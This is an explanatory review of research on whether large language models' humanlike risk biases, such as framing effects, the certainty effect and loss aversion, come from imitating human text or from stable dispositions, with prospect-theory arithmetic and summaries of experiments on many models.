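# Do language models' humanlike risky-choice biases reflect imitation or stable dispositions?

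## The biases, the two views and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, again and again, which word or piece of a word comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining the network learns to predict a vast body of writing, most of it by people. In post-training it learns to follow instructions and to give answers that meet the standards of human raters or of the developer. Researchers have put to these models the questions that psychologists use to study human decisions, and the answers often depart from the arithmetic in the same direction as people's answers do. A model may turn down a gamble for a smaller sure payment, change its pick when the wording turns a gain into a loss, or go on funding a failing project because money has already gone into it. ("Choosing", for a model, means here only that its output names one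 of the options.)

On the imitation view, a model shows humanlike biases because it reproduces human behaviour found in its training text or suggested by the prompt (the text an experimenter or user gives it). On the disposition view, the biases are a stable tendency of the trained model that governs its choices across wordings, roles and tasks. Which view is right affects what choices to expect when a model faces a decision unlike any in its training text. It also affects whether money-pump arguments, in which a series of individually acceptable trades leaves an agent with a sure loss, apply to such systems.

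### The biases in numbers

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a 20 percent chance of nothing has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. Risk attitude is how much expected value an agent gives up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. Someone who prefers $3,000 for certain to that gamble gives up $200 to avoid uncertainty. Someone who pays $10 for a lottery ticket worth $6 on average gives up $4 to take it on.

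Neither of these people has made a mistake. An expected-utility maximizer makes choices that fit maximizing the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility function, and it may value the fourth thousand dollars less than the first. Only inconsistent choices violate the theory, and a small change to the $3,000 example can produce them. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Let *u* be utility, with *u*($0) = 0. Anyone who took the sure $3,000 has *u*($3,000) > 0.8 *u*($4,000), and dividing by four gives 0.25 *u*($3,000) > 0.2 *u*($4,000). To be consistent, the same person must take the $3,000 gamble in the second choice. Many people switch to the $4,000 gamble instead, which psychologists call the certainty effect.

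The framing effect is a change in choice that occurs when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. In one version of a standard example, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, a different person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The safe option leaves either person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000 with equal odds. Yet people tend to choose the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

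Loss chasing means betting a larger share of one's remaining money after a loss. A gambler who bets $10 out of $100, loses, and then bets $27 of the remaining $90 has raised the share from 10 to 30 percent. A second bet of $10 would also be a larger share, about 11 percent, so a study that counted every rise in the share would find loss chasing in a gambler who never changes the bet.

The sunk-cost effect, also called escalation of commitment, is continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a firm has spent $60 million on a plant that needs another $40 million and will then bring in $30 million. Finishing it loses $10 million compared with stopping, whatever the firm has already spent. A manager who would refuse those terms on a new project but accepts them here shows the effect.

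### Prospect theory

Most experiments on models use the vocabulary of *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), an attempt to describe how people choose under risk. In this account, people assign value to gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than to final wealth. The value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) kept this shape when they revised the theory. It is often written as *v*(*x*) = *x*^σ for a gain and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^σ for a loss, where σ below 1 produces the flattening and λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, measures how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain.

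The framing example follows from the curve. With σ = 0.5, a sure gain of $500 has value 22.4 and an even chance of $1,000 has value 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8, so the person prefers the sure gain. For losses of the same size, the values are −22.4λ and −15.8λ, so the person prefers the gamble. Loss aversion affects the choice only when it involves both gains and losses. With λ = 2 and, for simplicity, σ = 1, an even bet to win $150 or lose $100 has an expected value of +$25 but a prospect-theory value of 0.5 × 150 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −25, so the person declines it.

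In a choice between two losses, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the value of both options, so it cannot change which one has the higher value. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran into this problem in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* when they fitted prospect theory to language models. When every outcome is a loss, a model with a large λ is hard to tell apart from one that very consistently picks the option it values more. The reliability of a published λ therefore depends on the gambles used to estimate it.

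Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are generally lower than the true probabilities but higher when the probabilities are small. If a person treats a 1 percent chance as 4 percent, a ticket with a 1 percent chance of $500 seems worth $20, although its expected value is $5. Kahneman and Tversky thought this overweighting might help explain why people like both insurance and gambling. The theory also offers an explanation for loss chasing and sunk costs. Someone whose reference point doesn't change after a loss is on the loss side of the value curve, where a gamble that might restore the old position is more appealing than accepting the loss.

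### How training could put these patterns into a model

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a model generates text. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far, and the software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. If a question about a gamble leaves 70 percent of the probability on "A" and 30 percent on "B", a hundred runs will give A about seventy times. A framing effect in a model is a shift in those probabilities, such as a drop from 70 to 40 percent for A. If an experimenter sets the software to take the likeliest token every time, a 51 to 49 split produces the same answers as a 99 to 1 split.

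Pretraining could tilt these probabilities because the training text includes accounts of people holding on to what they have, gamblers' stories of trying to win their money back, and textbooks that describe the psychologists' experiments and the usual answers. A network that predicts such text well will reproduce its patterns. Post-training could tilt the probabilities further, since people write many of the example answers and rate others, and they may favour answers that sound prudent.

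*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found signs of the second route. It measured the certainty effect as the share of answers choosing the $3,000-type option when it is certain, minus the share choosing it in the scaled-down version, so 0 means no bias and 1 the largest possible. OpenAI's original GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 0.00. A successor with instruction training scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. These models are now outdated, and the higher scores don't show whether post-training created the bias or brought out one already present from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) later argued for the latter.

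### The imitation view and the disposition view

The suspicion that models repeat what they have read dates from the first experiments. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles. It solved six, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given. But the puzzles are famous, so GPT-3 may have read them, and after small changes its answers no longer resembled a person's. For example, one puzzle describes a city where 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent, although the city has no black cabs.

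They concluded that such puzzles could not distinguish reasoning from parroting, and turned to more than 13,000 gambles. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance on these but worse than people. In a further analysis, modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's own, it showed three of the six human biases tested: the framing effect, the certainty effect and the overweighting of small probabilities. These results could still partly reflect parroting, because the analysis followed problem pairs from a very well-known paper.

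*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests that imitation can involve more than repeating text, because inferring what sort of author wrote a document helps a model predict the next word. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of the articles without labeling the author types. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted the first type, 33 percent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state at the average for the first type, the network wrote that type's propositions 89 percent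 of the time.

The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, yet it could write like an author who did. By the same reasoning, if the authors differed in caution rather than belief, the network would have no risk attitude of its own. It would only estimate which author's risk attitude fits the text.

Shanahan and colleagues go further. If a player asks a dialogue system to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, gives up, and regenerates the final answer several times, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, because it never settled on one. They hold that the same is true of the character it plays. The model keeps many characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, with no real voice underneath, so that it is "role-play all the way down". Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, applies the imitation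 view directly to risk, arguing that the models acquired human bias along with human language.

These arguments are strongest for a model that has only been pretrained. Andreas grants that real models infer a text's author much less cleanly than his toy model did, and Shanahan and colleagues deliberately set post-training aside. Commercial assistants go through a great deal of post-training, which may well narrow the many characters to one with settled habits.

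The disposition view has fewer outright defenders. It mostly appears as a working assumption, since anyone who fits a σ or a λ to a model's choices is treating the model's attitude to risk as something that can be measured once and applied to later decisions. Differences between models also offer some support. If biases came straight from human writing, models trained on much the same text should show much the same biases, yet Payne, who emphasizes the role of language, finds a distinct "cognitive personality" in each model he tested. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers do not publish enough about their training text to rule it out as the source of the differences, and a less capable model may simply misread more of the questions.

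### Origin and persistence

Payne can hold both opinions without contradiction, because where the pattern came from and whether it persists are separate questions. A child picks up an accent by imitation and may keep it for life, in every conversation. A model could likewise absorb the human dislike of losses from its training text and then apply it everywhere, including in situations that no human ever wrote about. The answers to the two questions give four combinations.

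| | Persists across wordings, roles and tasks | Changes with wording, role or task |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes from human behaviour in text** | The model absorbs loss aversion from its reading and shows it in any gamble, however unfamiliar | The model bets like a desperate gambler when the prompt reads like a gambler's story, and otherwise does not |
| **Comes from something else in training** | Rewards for correct sums leave a model that picks the higher expected value everywhere | Raters reward caution in questions about savings, and the caution disappears in a game |

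The top left cell fits both views. They conflict only where imitation means following cues in the current prompt, as in the top right cell. Evidence that a bias began in pretraining text therefore does little to weaken the disposition view, though papers sometimes present it as if it did. Likewise, a bias that persists through every rewording may still have been copied from that text.

Persistence alone would make the disposition view trivial. A model's parameters stay fixed between training runs, so some fixed rule always links its prompts to its answer probabilities. Even a model that takes risks in sports stories, avoids them in business stories and does the reverse in French would have a "stable tendency" in this sense. The disposition view is informative only if the tendency can be stated briefly and predicts choices in situations nobody has tried yet. The tendency need not hold everywhere.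 One that survives rewording but does not carry over from lotteries to investments would still count as a disposition, though a narrow one.

### The character position

A third position attributes the tendency to a character that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the fullest statement of this position. In their account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with that character. The network itself might have no attitude to risk while the Assistant has a definite one, just as a novelist who isn't afraid of flying can write a character who is.

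This position agrees with the imitation view about where the tendency came from, because the network built the Assistant from people in its training text. It predicts much the same everyday behaviour as the disposition view, but the predictions differ when the prompt calls for a different character. Once a system acts in the world, whether the caution is "really" the model's may matter less. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that when an assistant makes plans, buys things and sends emails for a user, there is little difference between role play and the real thing. Shanahan and colleagues had already called the distinction "a little moot" in such cases.

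Marks and colleagues say they do not know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and one of their experiments suggests that the boundary between the Assistant and the rest of the model is blurred. In their prompt, a user says they will flip a coin and ask for a harmless sum about dice if it lands heads, or for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, while the user is still speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its underlying pretrained network gave roughly even odds across many variants. The Assistant's preference apparently affected the prediction of a result that the user was reporting. This is some evidence for a tendency of the model as a whole, but it concerns a strong aversion to doing harm, and a mild preference for sure payments might not spread in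 the same way.

### Six tests

Six kinds of test bear on these positions. The predictions below are for each position in its plain form.

| Test | Imitation view | Disposition view | Character position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: the same gamble in new words | Choices follow the wording, most of all where it resembles familiar human stories | The same lean in every wording, apart from chance | As the disposition view, while the default character answers |
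| Reported human behaviour: the prompt states what most people chose | Choices move towards the report, even a false one | Little movement | Some movement, as with a person who takes others' choices as advice |
| Change of persona: the prompt assigns a role | The model takes on the risk attitude that text links with the role | The default lean shows through in every role | The lean goes when the default character goes, and returns with it |
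| Change of task: lotteries, investments, repeated bets | The bias appears where human writing about that task shows it | A model more cautious than others in one task is more cautious in the rest | As the disposition view, for the default character |
| Cost of the bias: the experimenter raises the expected value lost | The choice follows the story, whatever the price | The model gives up a steady amount and then switches | As the disposition view, for the default character |
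| Retraining: further training on other data | New data about human choices brings new biases | The bias survives unrelated training, and a shift in one task carries over to others | Training that alters the character shifts many of its traits together |

The effect of rewording is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a framing effect is itself a reaction to wording. If a model is stably susceptible to framing, the gap between its choices in the gain and loss versions should be similar in size across topics such as surgery, football and shares. Reports of what other people chose are also hard to interpret, because even a person with firm habits gives some weight to what others did. The size of the shift in the model's choices therefore matters more than whether they shift at all. The best check is a false report that contradicts the usual human pattern, because copying human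 behaviour learned in training and responding to the prompt would then lead to opposite choices.

Varying the prize in a gamble can distinguish a stable risk preference from imitation. If a model takes a sure $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, the experimenter can raise the prize to $5,000, then $8,000, and see where the model switches to the gamble. An agent with a fixed risk attitude has a switching point, which should stay about the same when hospital beds of equal worth replace the money. If the model is imitating people, the point could change with the story, or the model might never switch because people in such stories take the sure thing.

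Of the six tests, only retraining directly tests where a bias came from. An experimenter who changes only the training data can see which data produced the bias, whereas the other five tests mostly measure how far it extends. Few laboratories can afford to repeat pretraining from scratch for this purpose, so most such studies vary the later, cheaper stage of training and infer the effect of pretraining by comparing models that share it.

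## Experiments that reword the same choice

In the rewording test, researchers keep a gamble's outcomes and probabilities the same, change only the words, and count how often the choice changes.

### The 600-lives problem

The standard test comes from an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose one of two programs. Some participants read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and others read them in terms of deaths.

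| Program | Gain wording | Loss wording | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 200 people live | 400 people die | 200 |
| Risky | One chance in three that all 600 live, otherwise nobody lives | One chance in three that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 die | 600 or 0, on average 200 |

The last column is the same for both wordings. If *u*(*n*) is the utility of *n* survivors, the safe program is worth *u*(200) and the risky one is worth ⅓ *u*(600) + ⅔ *u*(0). Neither value depends on the wording, so an expected-utility maximizer ranks the programs the same way both times, however cautious it is. But in the original experiment, 72 percent of people picked the safe program under the gain wording and 22 percent picked it under the loss wording.

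Prospect theory explains the switch the same way it explains the example of the $500 gain or loss. Readers who count survivors are choosing between gains and prefer the sure option, while readers who count deaths are choosing between losses and prefer the gamble.

The two versions are the same choice only if "200 people are saved" means exactly 200. Someone who takes it to mean at least 200 has a good reason to prefer the safe program, but only in the gain wording. Payne cites experiments by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect in humans largely disappeared once Mandel accounted for how people read such numbers.

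### Gain and loss wording in six models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models this problem and three variants of it. The variants replace the people with $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of town equipment in the path of a storm, and 600 hectares of forest near a wildfire. The safe option always saves a third. The gamble saves everything or nothing, and the chance of saving everything is one in three for the outbreak and the storm and between 10 and 50 percent for the other two. Each model answered each version 30 times with a single letter and no written reasoning, with the options in random order.

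The models took the safe option far less often under the loss wording. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, took it 84 percent of the time under the gain wording and 5 percent under the loss wording. The table gives the gap between the two shares in percentage points, including when the models could first read two or four "information cards" about the options.

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
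|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Each model chose its cards from seven titles, such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case", and each card gave one line about each option. Reading two cards narrowed the gap in every model, but GPT-4o-mini had a wider gap with four cards than with none.

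Chandramouli and Gernand give two reasons why the table doesn't prove that information removes the framing effect. First, a model answered in one step when it had no cards, but with cards it named them before choosing, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. Second, the cards favour the safe option. In the outbreak problem, they add that the gamble takes effect about two weeks late and has unknown side effects. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under the gain wording, so cards that favour safety could only raise its share of safe choices under the loss wording, which rose from 38 to 89 percent. The gap would narrow even if GPT-4.1 were just as sensitive to wording as before. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a statistical model that uses odds instead of percentages, the loss wording cut its odds of a safe choice about eightfold, both with no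 cards and with four.

They also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards each. When students opened no card or one, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under the gain wording and 49 percent under the loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither clearly differs from zero. But every student saw the outbreak and fund scenarios worded as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios worded as losses. The 19-point gap therefore combines the effects of wording, topic and order. Students who opened more cards may also have already differed from the rest. Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the size of the students' gap with the models' gaps.

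### Changing the story around the odds

Payne kept the odds and payoffs fixed and varied the story. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4, the last both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Every scenario offered three options, each with an expected value of half a point: a sure half point, an even chance of one point, and a one-in-four chance of two. In one story, a coach chooses tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The score is tied in the gain version, and the team is 15 points behind in the loss version.

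The table adds up the answers of all five models and gives the share that took either of the risky options.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 11% | 92% |
| Border dispute | 33% | 75% |
| Border dispute, in French | 60% | 75% |
| Maritime crisis | 45% | 76% |
| Trade route | 18% | 12% |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% |
| Career change | 57% | 12% |

The championship game shows the textbook framing effect at nearly its largest possible size. The career story reverses the effect in all five models, and the merger story hardly shows it. Translating the border dispute into French almost doubled the share of risky answers in the gain version. The models that wrote out their reasoning were no more resistant to framing than the others. If a model had one risk attitude, or even one fixed susceptibility to framing, these rows should be much more alike.

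But the two versions of each story differ in more than wording. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left loses by playing safe, so a gamble makes sense even for a cautious person, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice. A worker whose industry is collapsing has good reason to take the guaranteed job. In the 600-lives problem, both frames describe the same final outcomes, but here the starting position changes with the frame. Some of the shifts in the table may be sensible responses to different situations.

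Payne then removed the stories. GPT-4o and o3 received the same three options in mathematical notation, with a starting state below zero for the loss version and at zero for the gain version. Both models worked out that the options were equal. The o3 model said it was indifferent in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne made them pick one, they chose the sure option in all 399 valid answers across both versions. He concludes that the framing effect depends on language because it disappeared without the stories.

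The mathematical test is weaker evidence than it seems that the bias depends on natural language. The prompt defined the value of a change Δ as *V*(Δ) = Δ, so each point counts the same whether it is gained or lost and however many there already are. That definition rules out both loss aversion and the flattening curve of prospect theory, and o3 cited it to explain its indifference. The result shows that the two models can apply a value function given in the prompt. A prompt that tested whether the bias depends on natural language would have to leave the value of gains and losses unspecified.

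The forced choices show a preference for certainty that persisted when the choice changed from gain to loss, as the disposition view would predict. But the sure option had the same expected value as the gamble, so the preference might be just a habit for breaking ties.

### Why studies disagree about reasoning models

The 20 models that Ge and colleagues tested fell into two sharply different groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. They hardly reacted to framing or to the order of the options. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted strongly to both. Tests on open models, whose training stages are public, suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the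 two groups.

They also compared described odds with experienced ones. In one condition the prompt stated the probabilities, and in the other it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models only read these payoffs and did not make the earlier choices themselves. All the frontier models moved away from expected value when they had to infer the odds from a list, modestly for most reasoning models and by a large amount for conversational ones. The 360 people who took the same test moved closer to expected value.

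The divide on framing depends on an unusual measure. Ge and colleagues turned gains into losses of the same size, rather than describing one outcome in two ways. For example, a choice between a sure gain of 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000 became a choice between a sure loss of 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000. Their consistency score is 1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|, averaged over the questions, where *p* is the share of runs that pick the gamble for gains and *q* is the share that pick it for losses. A model gets the maximum score of 1 when its choice flips with the sign.

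An agent that maximizes expected value switches options, taking the gamble for gains (4,000 on average against 3,500) and the sure loss for losses. But a person who follows the human pattern that prospect theory describes also switches, taking the sure gain and then gambling to avoid the sure loss. A cautious expected-utility maximizer, who takes the sure option both times, scores zero, as does a model that always picks the first option. The score therefore does not show whether a model would change its answer to the 600-lives problem.

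This explains most of the apparent disagreement with Chandramouli and Gernand, who tested no reasoning models and switched off thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models tested in both studies, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are sensitive to framing in both.

The results of Ge and colleagues still conflict with studies, such as Payne's, that found framing effects in reasoning models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and the law. Each prompt had two versions, one giving, for example, an 80 percent chance of success and the other a 20 percent chance of not succeeding. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of cases. It flipped between yes and no in only 0.6 percent of cases. When the loss wording changed the advice, models usually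 moved from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". The recommendation changed in 33.4 percent of cases for GPT-5 and 32.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been one of the steady models in the test by Ge and colleagues.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared matched reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families on 30 short decision stories. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The stories cover six biases, including framing, so the results are weaker evidence about framing specifically.

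The studies differ in whether arithmetic can settle the question.

| Study | Reasoning models | Change between versions | Does expected value pick a winner? | Framing effect in reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several open models | Gains become equal losses | Yes | Little |
| Payne | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | Story and starting position | No, all options tie | As large as in other models |
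| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chance of success or of failure | No, the prompt asks for advice | About a third of recommendations change |

Training in mathematics may teach a model to choose the option with the higher expected value. When the options have equal expected value, or when the question has no numerical answer, the model has to rely on something else, and the wording may then affect its choice. One of o3's answers to Payne's military scenarios fits this explanation. The model calculated that all three options were worth half a point, noted the tie, and chose based on deterrence and the risk of escalation. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly. A direct test would give the same reasoning models one story with odds that make the options tie and with odds that don't.

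### Puzzles the model may have read

A model's answer to the 600-lives problem could be recalled from the published result, and Binz and Schulz turned away from famous puzzles because of the same concern. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a general problem for psychological tests of models. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall questions from widely used personality and attitude questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score.

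Chandramouli and Gernand's study suggests that contamination matters for framing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o lost nearly all their sensitivity to wording once they had cards, except in the outbreak scenario that mentions 400 deaths. Without that topic, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. The outbreak scenario is the closest to the published puzzle, but it is also the only one in which people die, so the mention of deaths could explain the exception equally well.

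*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. In the original version, the loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, but in an edited version it lowered that probability by 11. Jev still picked the sure thing nearly every time in the original version, so counting only its answers would have missed most of the effect.

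Rephrasing the puzzle is the easiest remedy for memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examined a well-known test of general knowledge, found that rephrasing deals with word-for-word recall but that detecting more diffuse memories takes new material. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that a minor variation on a known task may also count as contaminated. By that standard, the storm and wildfire scenarios are doubtful, because they keep the original's number 600 and its option of saving a third for certain.

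Another approach tests for memorization using the model's probabilities. A memorized text becomes easy to predict after its first few words, so *LogProber* (2024) adds up the log probabilities that a model gives to each successive token of a question. The total keeps falling for an unfamiliar text but soon levels off for a memorized one. The method fits the curve −*A*(1 − e^(−*Bx*)) to the totals, where *x* is the position in the text, and a large *B* means the total levels off early. *Centaur* (2024), which describes a language model built to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, applied this check to each experiment in its collection and found no sign of contamination. However, the check detects only familiar wording, and a model could have learned that people gamble to avoid losses without memorizing any particular question.

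Newly written items protect better against memorized answers. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, and Payne used original stories with three options instead of the classic two. He argues that his results rule out simple recall of the prospect theory literature. A model that had learned only "gamble when facing losses" would have gambled in the career story too, but all five models did the opposite. This is a good argument against recall of the published result, but the models may still be imitating in a broader sense, by absorbing how people talk about careers, sport and war and choosing as the characters in such texts would.

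### Whether the pattern matches people's

A fixed attitude to outcomes can't explain a choice that reverses when only the wording changes. The no-card results are therefore strong evidence against the simplest disposition view for the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, apart from the doubt about what "200 saved" means. But people also change their answers when the wording changes, and a stable susceptibility to framing would still be a disposition. If a model is instead reproducing human answers, its framing effects should resemble people's in direction, size and what triggers them.

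The models shifted in the same direction as people in the 600-lives problem and its relatives, where all six gambled more under the loss wording. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the loss wording described a single course of action and made advice more cautious. This also has a human counterpart, since people tend to judge a thing more harshly when its description names the bad side. Models and people differed on gambles presented as lists of past payoffs, where people moved towards expected value and the models moved away from it. Payne's career story cannot be compared with human choices because he tested no people, but he cites human studies showing that attitudes to risk vary with the subject. In one, people in seven European countries were more cautious about a health problem than about an equivalent problem with a bomb.

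The models' gaps range from 27 to 79 points, which includes the original human gap of 50 but not the students' 19. *CogBias* (2026) describes the human effect as robust and moderate in size, and notes reports of exaggerated effects in some models trained to follow instructions. A model that gave answers in the same proportions as people do would be unlikely to exaggerate the effect. Exaggeration would make more sense if the model had learned the textbook summary that people gamble to avoid losses, or if post-training had turned a 60–40 lean into a 95–5 one.

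Models resemble people least in what triggers the biases. Without cards, the models' gaps differed by as much as 50 points between the original wording and paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss frame. With cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap still varied by 35 to 48 points. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models react much more strongly than people do to the order of the options. These swings are hard to explain either as imitation of human choices or as a stable disposition, which should survive a paraphrase. They suggest that some of the apparent humanlike bias in direct-answering models is a reaction to surface features of the prompt.

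Researchers could compare models with people more reliably by giving both the same new stories and checking whether the stories with the largest framing effects in people also have the largest effects in the model. A useful pair of wordings would be "200 people are saved" and "exactly 200 people are saved and 400 die". If Mandel is right, people's framing effect should shrink under the second wording, and a model that reproduces human reading habits should show the same drop. Even a close match would not show where the effect came from, because rewording does not change what the model has read about people.

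## Direct tests of imitation: reported human behaviour and comparisons of training

Researchers can vary a model's exposure to text about people in two ways. They can add a report of human behaviour to the prompt and see whether the model's choices move towards it, or they can compare models that were trained differently. Adding a report is far cheaper and has produced the most striking evidence of imitation. But text in a prompt affects a model differently from text in its training data, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

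### Two currencies of equal value

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, both from 2024. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were objectively equal, exchanging one for one, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In half the sessions, they swapped the two currencies. The models chose between a sure payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal odds.

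The lottery always pays 10 units, so a model that acted on the exchange rate would never choose a sure payment of 8 or 5. When the sure payment was 10, 37.5 percent of sessions took it in the currency that people favoured but not in the other. When it was 5, the share fell to 17 percent. Copying became less common as it cost more money, but it still occurred in some sessions when it halved the payment.

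The sessions that accepted a sure 5 Tenits went well beyond what the report implied, because even a faithful copy of the people in it would have refused that amount. Someone who prefers 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas values a Tana at less than 11/12 of a Tenit. If a Tana is worth *t* Tenits, the lottery is worth 5 + 5*t* Tenits on average. A sure 8 Tenits is worth more than that only if *t* is below 0.6, and a sure 5 is worth less than the lottery as long as a Tana is worth anything.

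Yechiam and Tarabeih acknowledge that following the crowd might be sensible here, since people could have an unstated reason for liking Tenits. They therefore ran a second version in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would also choose the larger sums, so these choices don't reveal a preference for either currency. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o inferred in its written answers that people preferred that currency.

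The prompt may make the error more understandable. Both versions introduced the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and a reader who believes this will expect a real preference and check the examples less closely. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give the task to people, who might have made the same mistake. The favoured currency also came first in the description of the lottery, which could matter for models that react to order.

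### Reports from 43 and 10,583 people

The third experiment gave the model a report of a fictitious study in which people could accept or refuse six coin-toss bets, each of which won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version of the report people were loss averse: 60 percent accepted the bet with a $2 loss, 40 percent the one with a $5 loss, and almost nobody the one with a $7 loss. In the version that Yechiam and Tarabeih call gain seeking, 80 percent accepted the bet with a $5 loss and 65 percent the even bet, with a $6 loss. The report gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. The model then made its own choices.

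Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, by dividing the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest it accepted, then averaging the two results. A model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 loss has λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35. The scale is coarse, so even an agent that maximizes expected value may not score exactly 1. It accepts losses up to $5, refuses a $7 loss, and is indifferent to a $6 loss. It scores 1.10 if it refuses the $6 loss and 0.93 if it accepts, so an estimate in that range is not evidence of loss aversion.

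The table gives the average λ for each model. The second column gives λ calculated with the same formula from the majority choices in the reported human data, counting the one evenly split bet as accepted.

| Report in the prompt | Majority in the report | GPT-4o, 43 people | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
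| Gain seeking | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Qwen's averages matched the majority almost exactly under both reports, while GPT-4o's moved only part of the way. But the majority in the "gain seeking" report accepted every bet up to the even one and refused the bet with a $7 loss, as an expected-value maximizer might. Only in the loss-averse report, then, could copying the majority lead a model to give up expected winnings.

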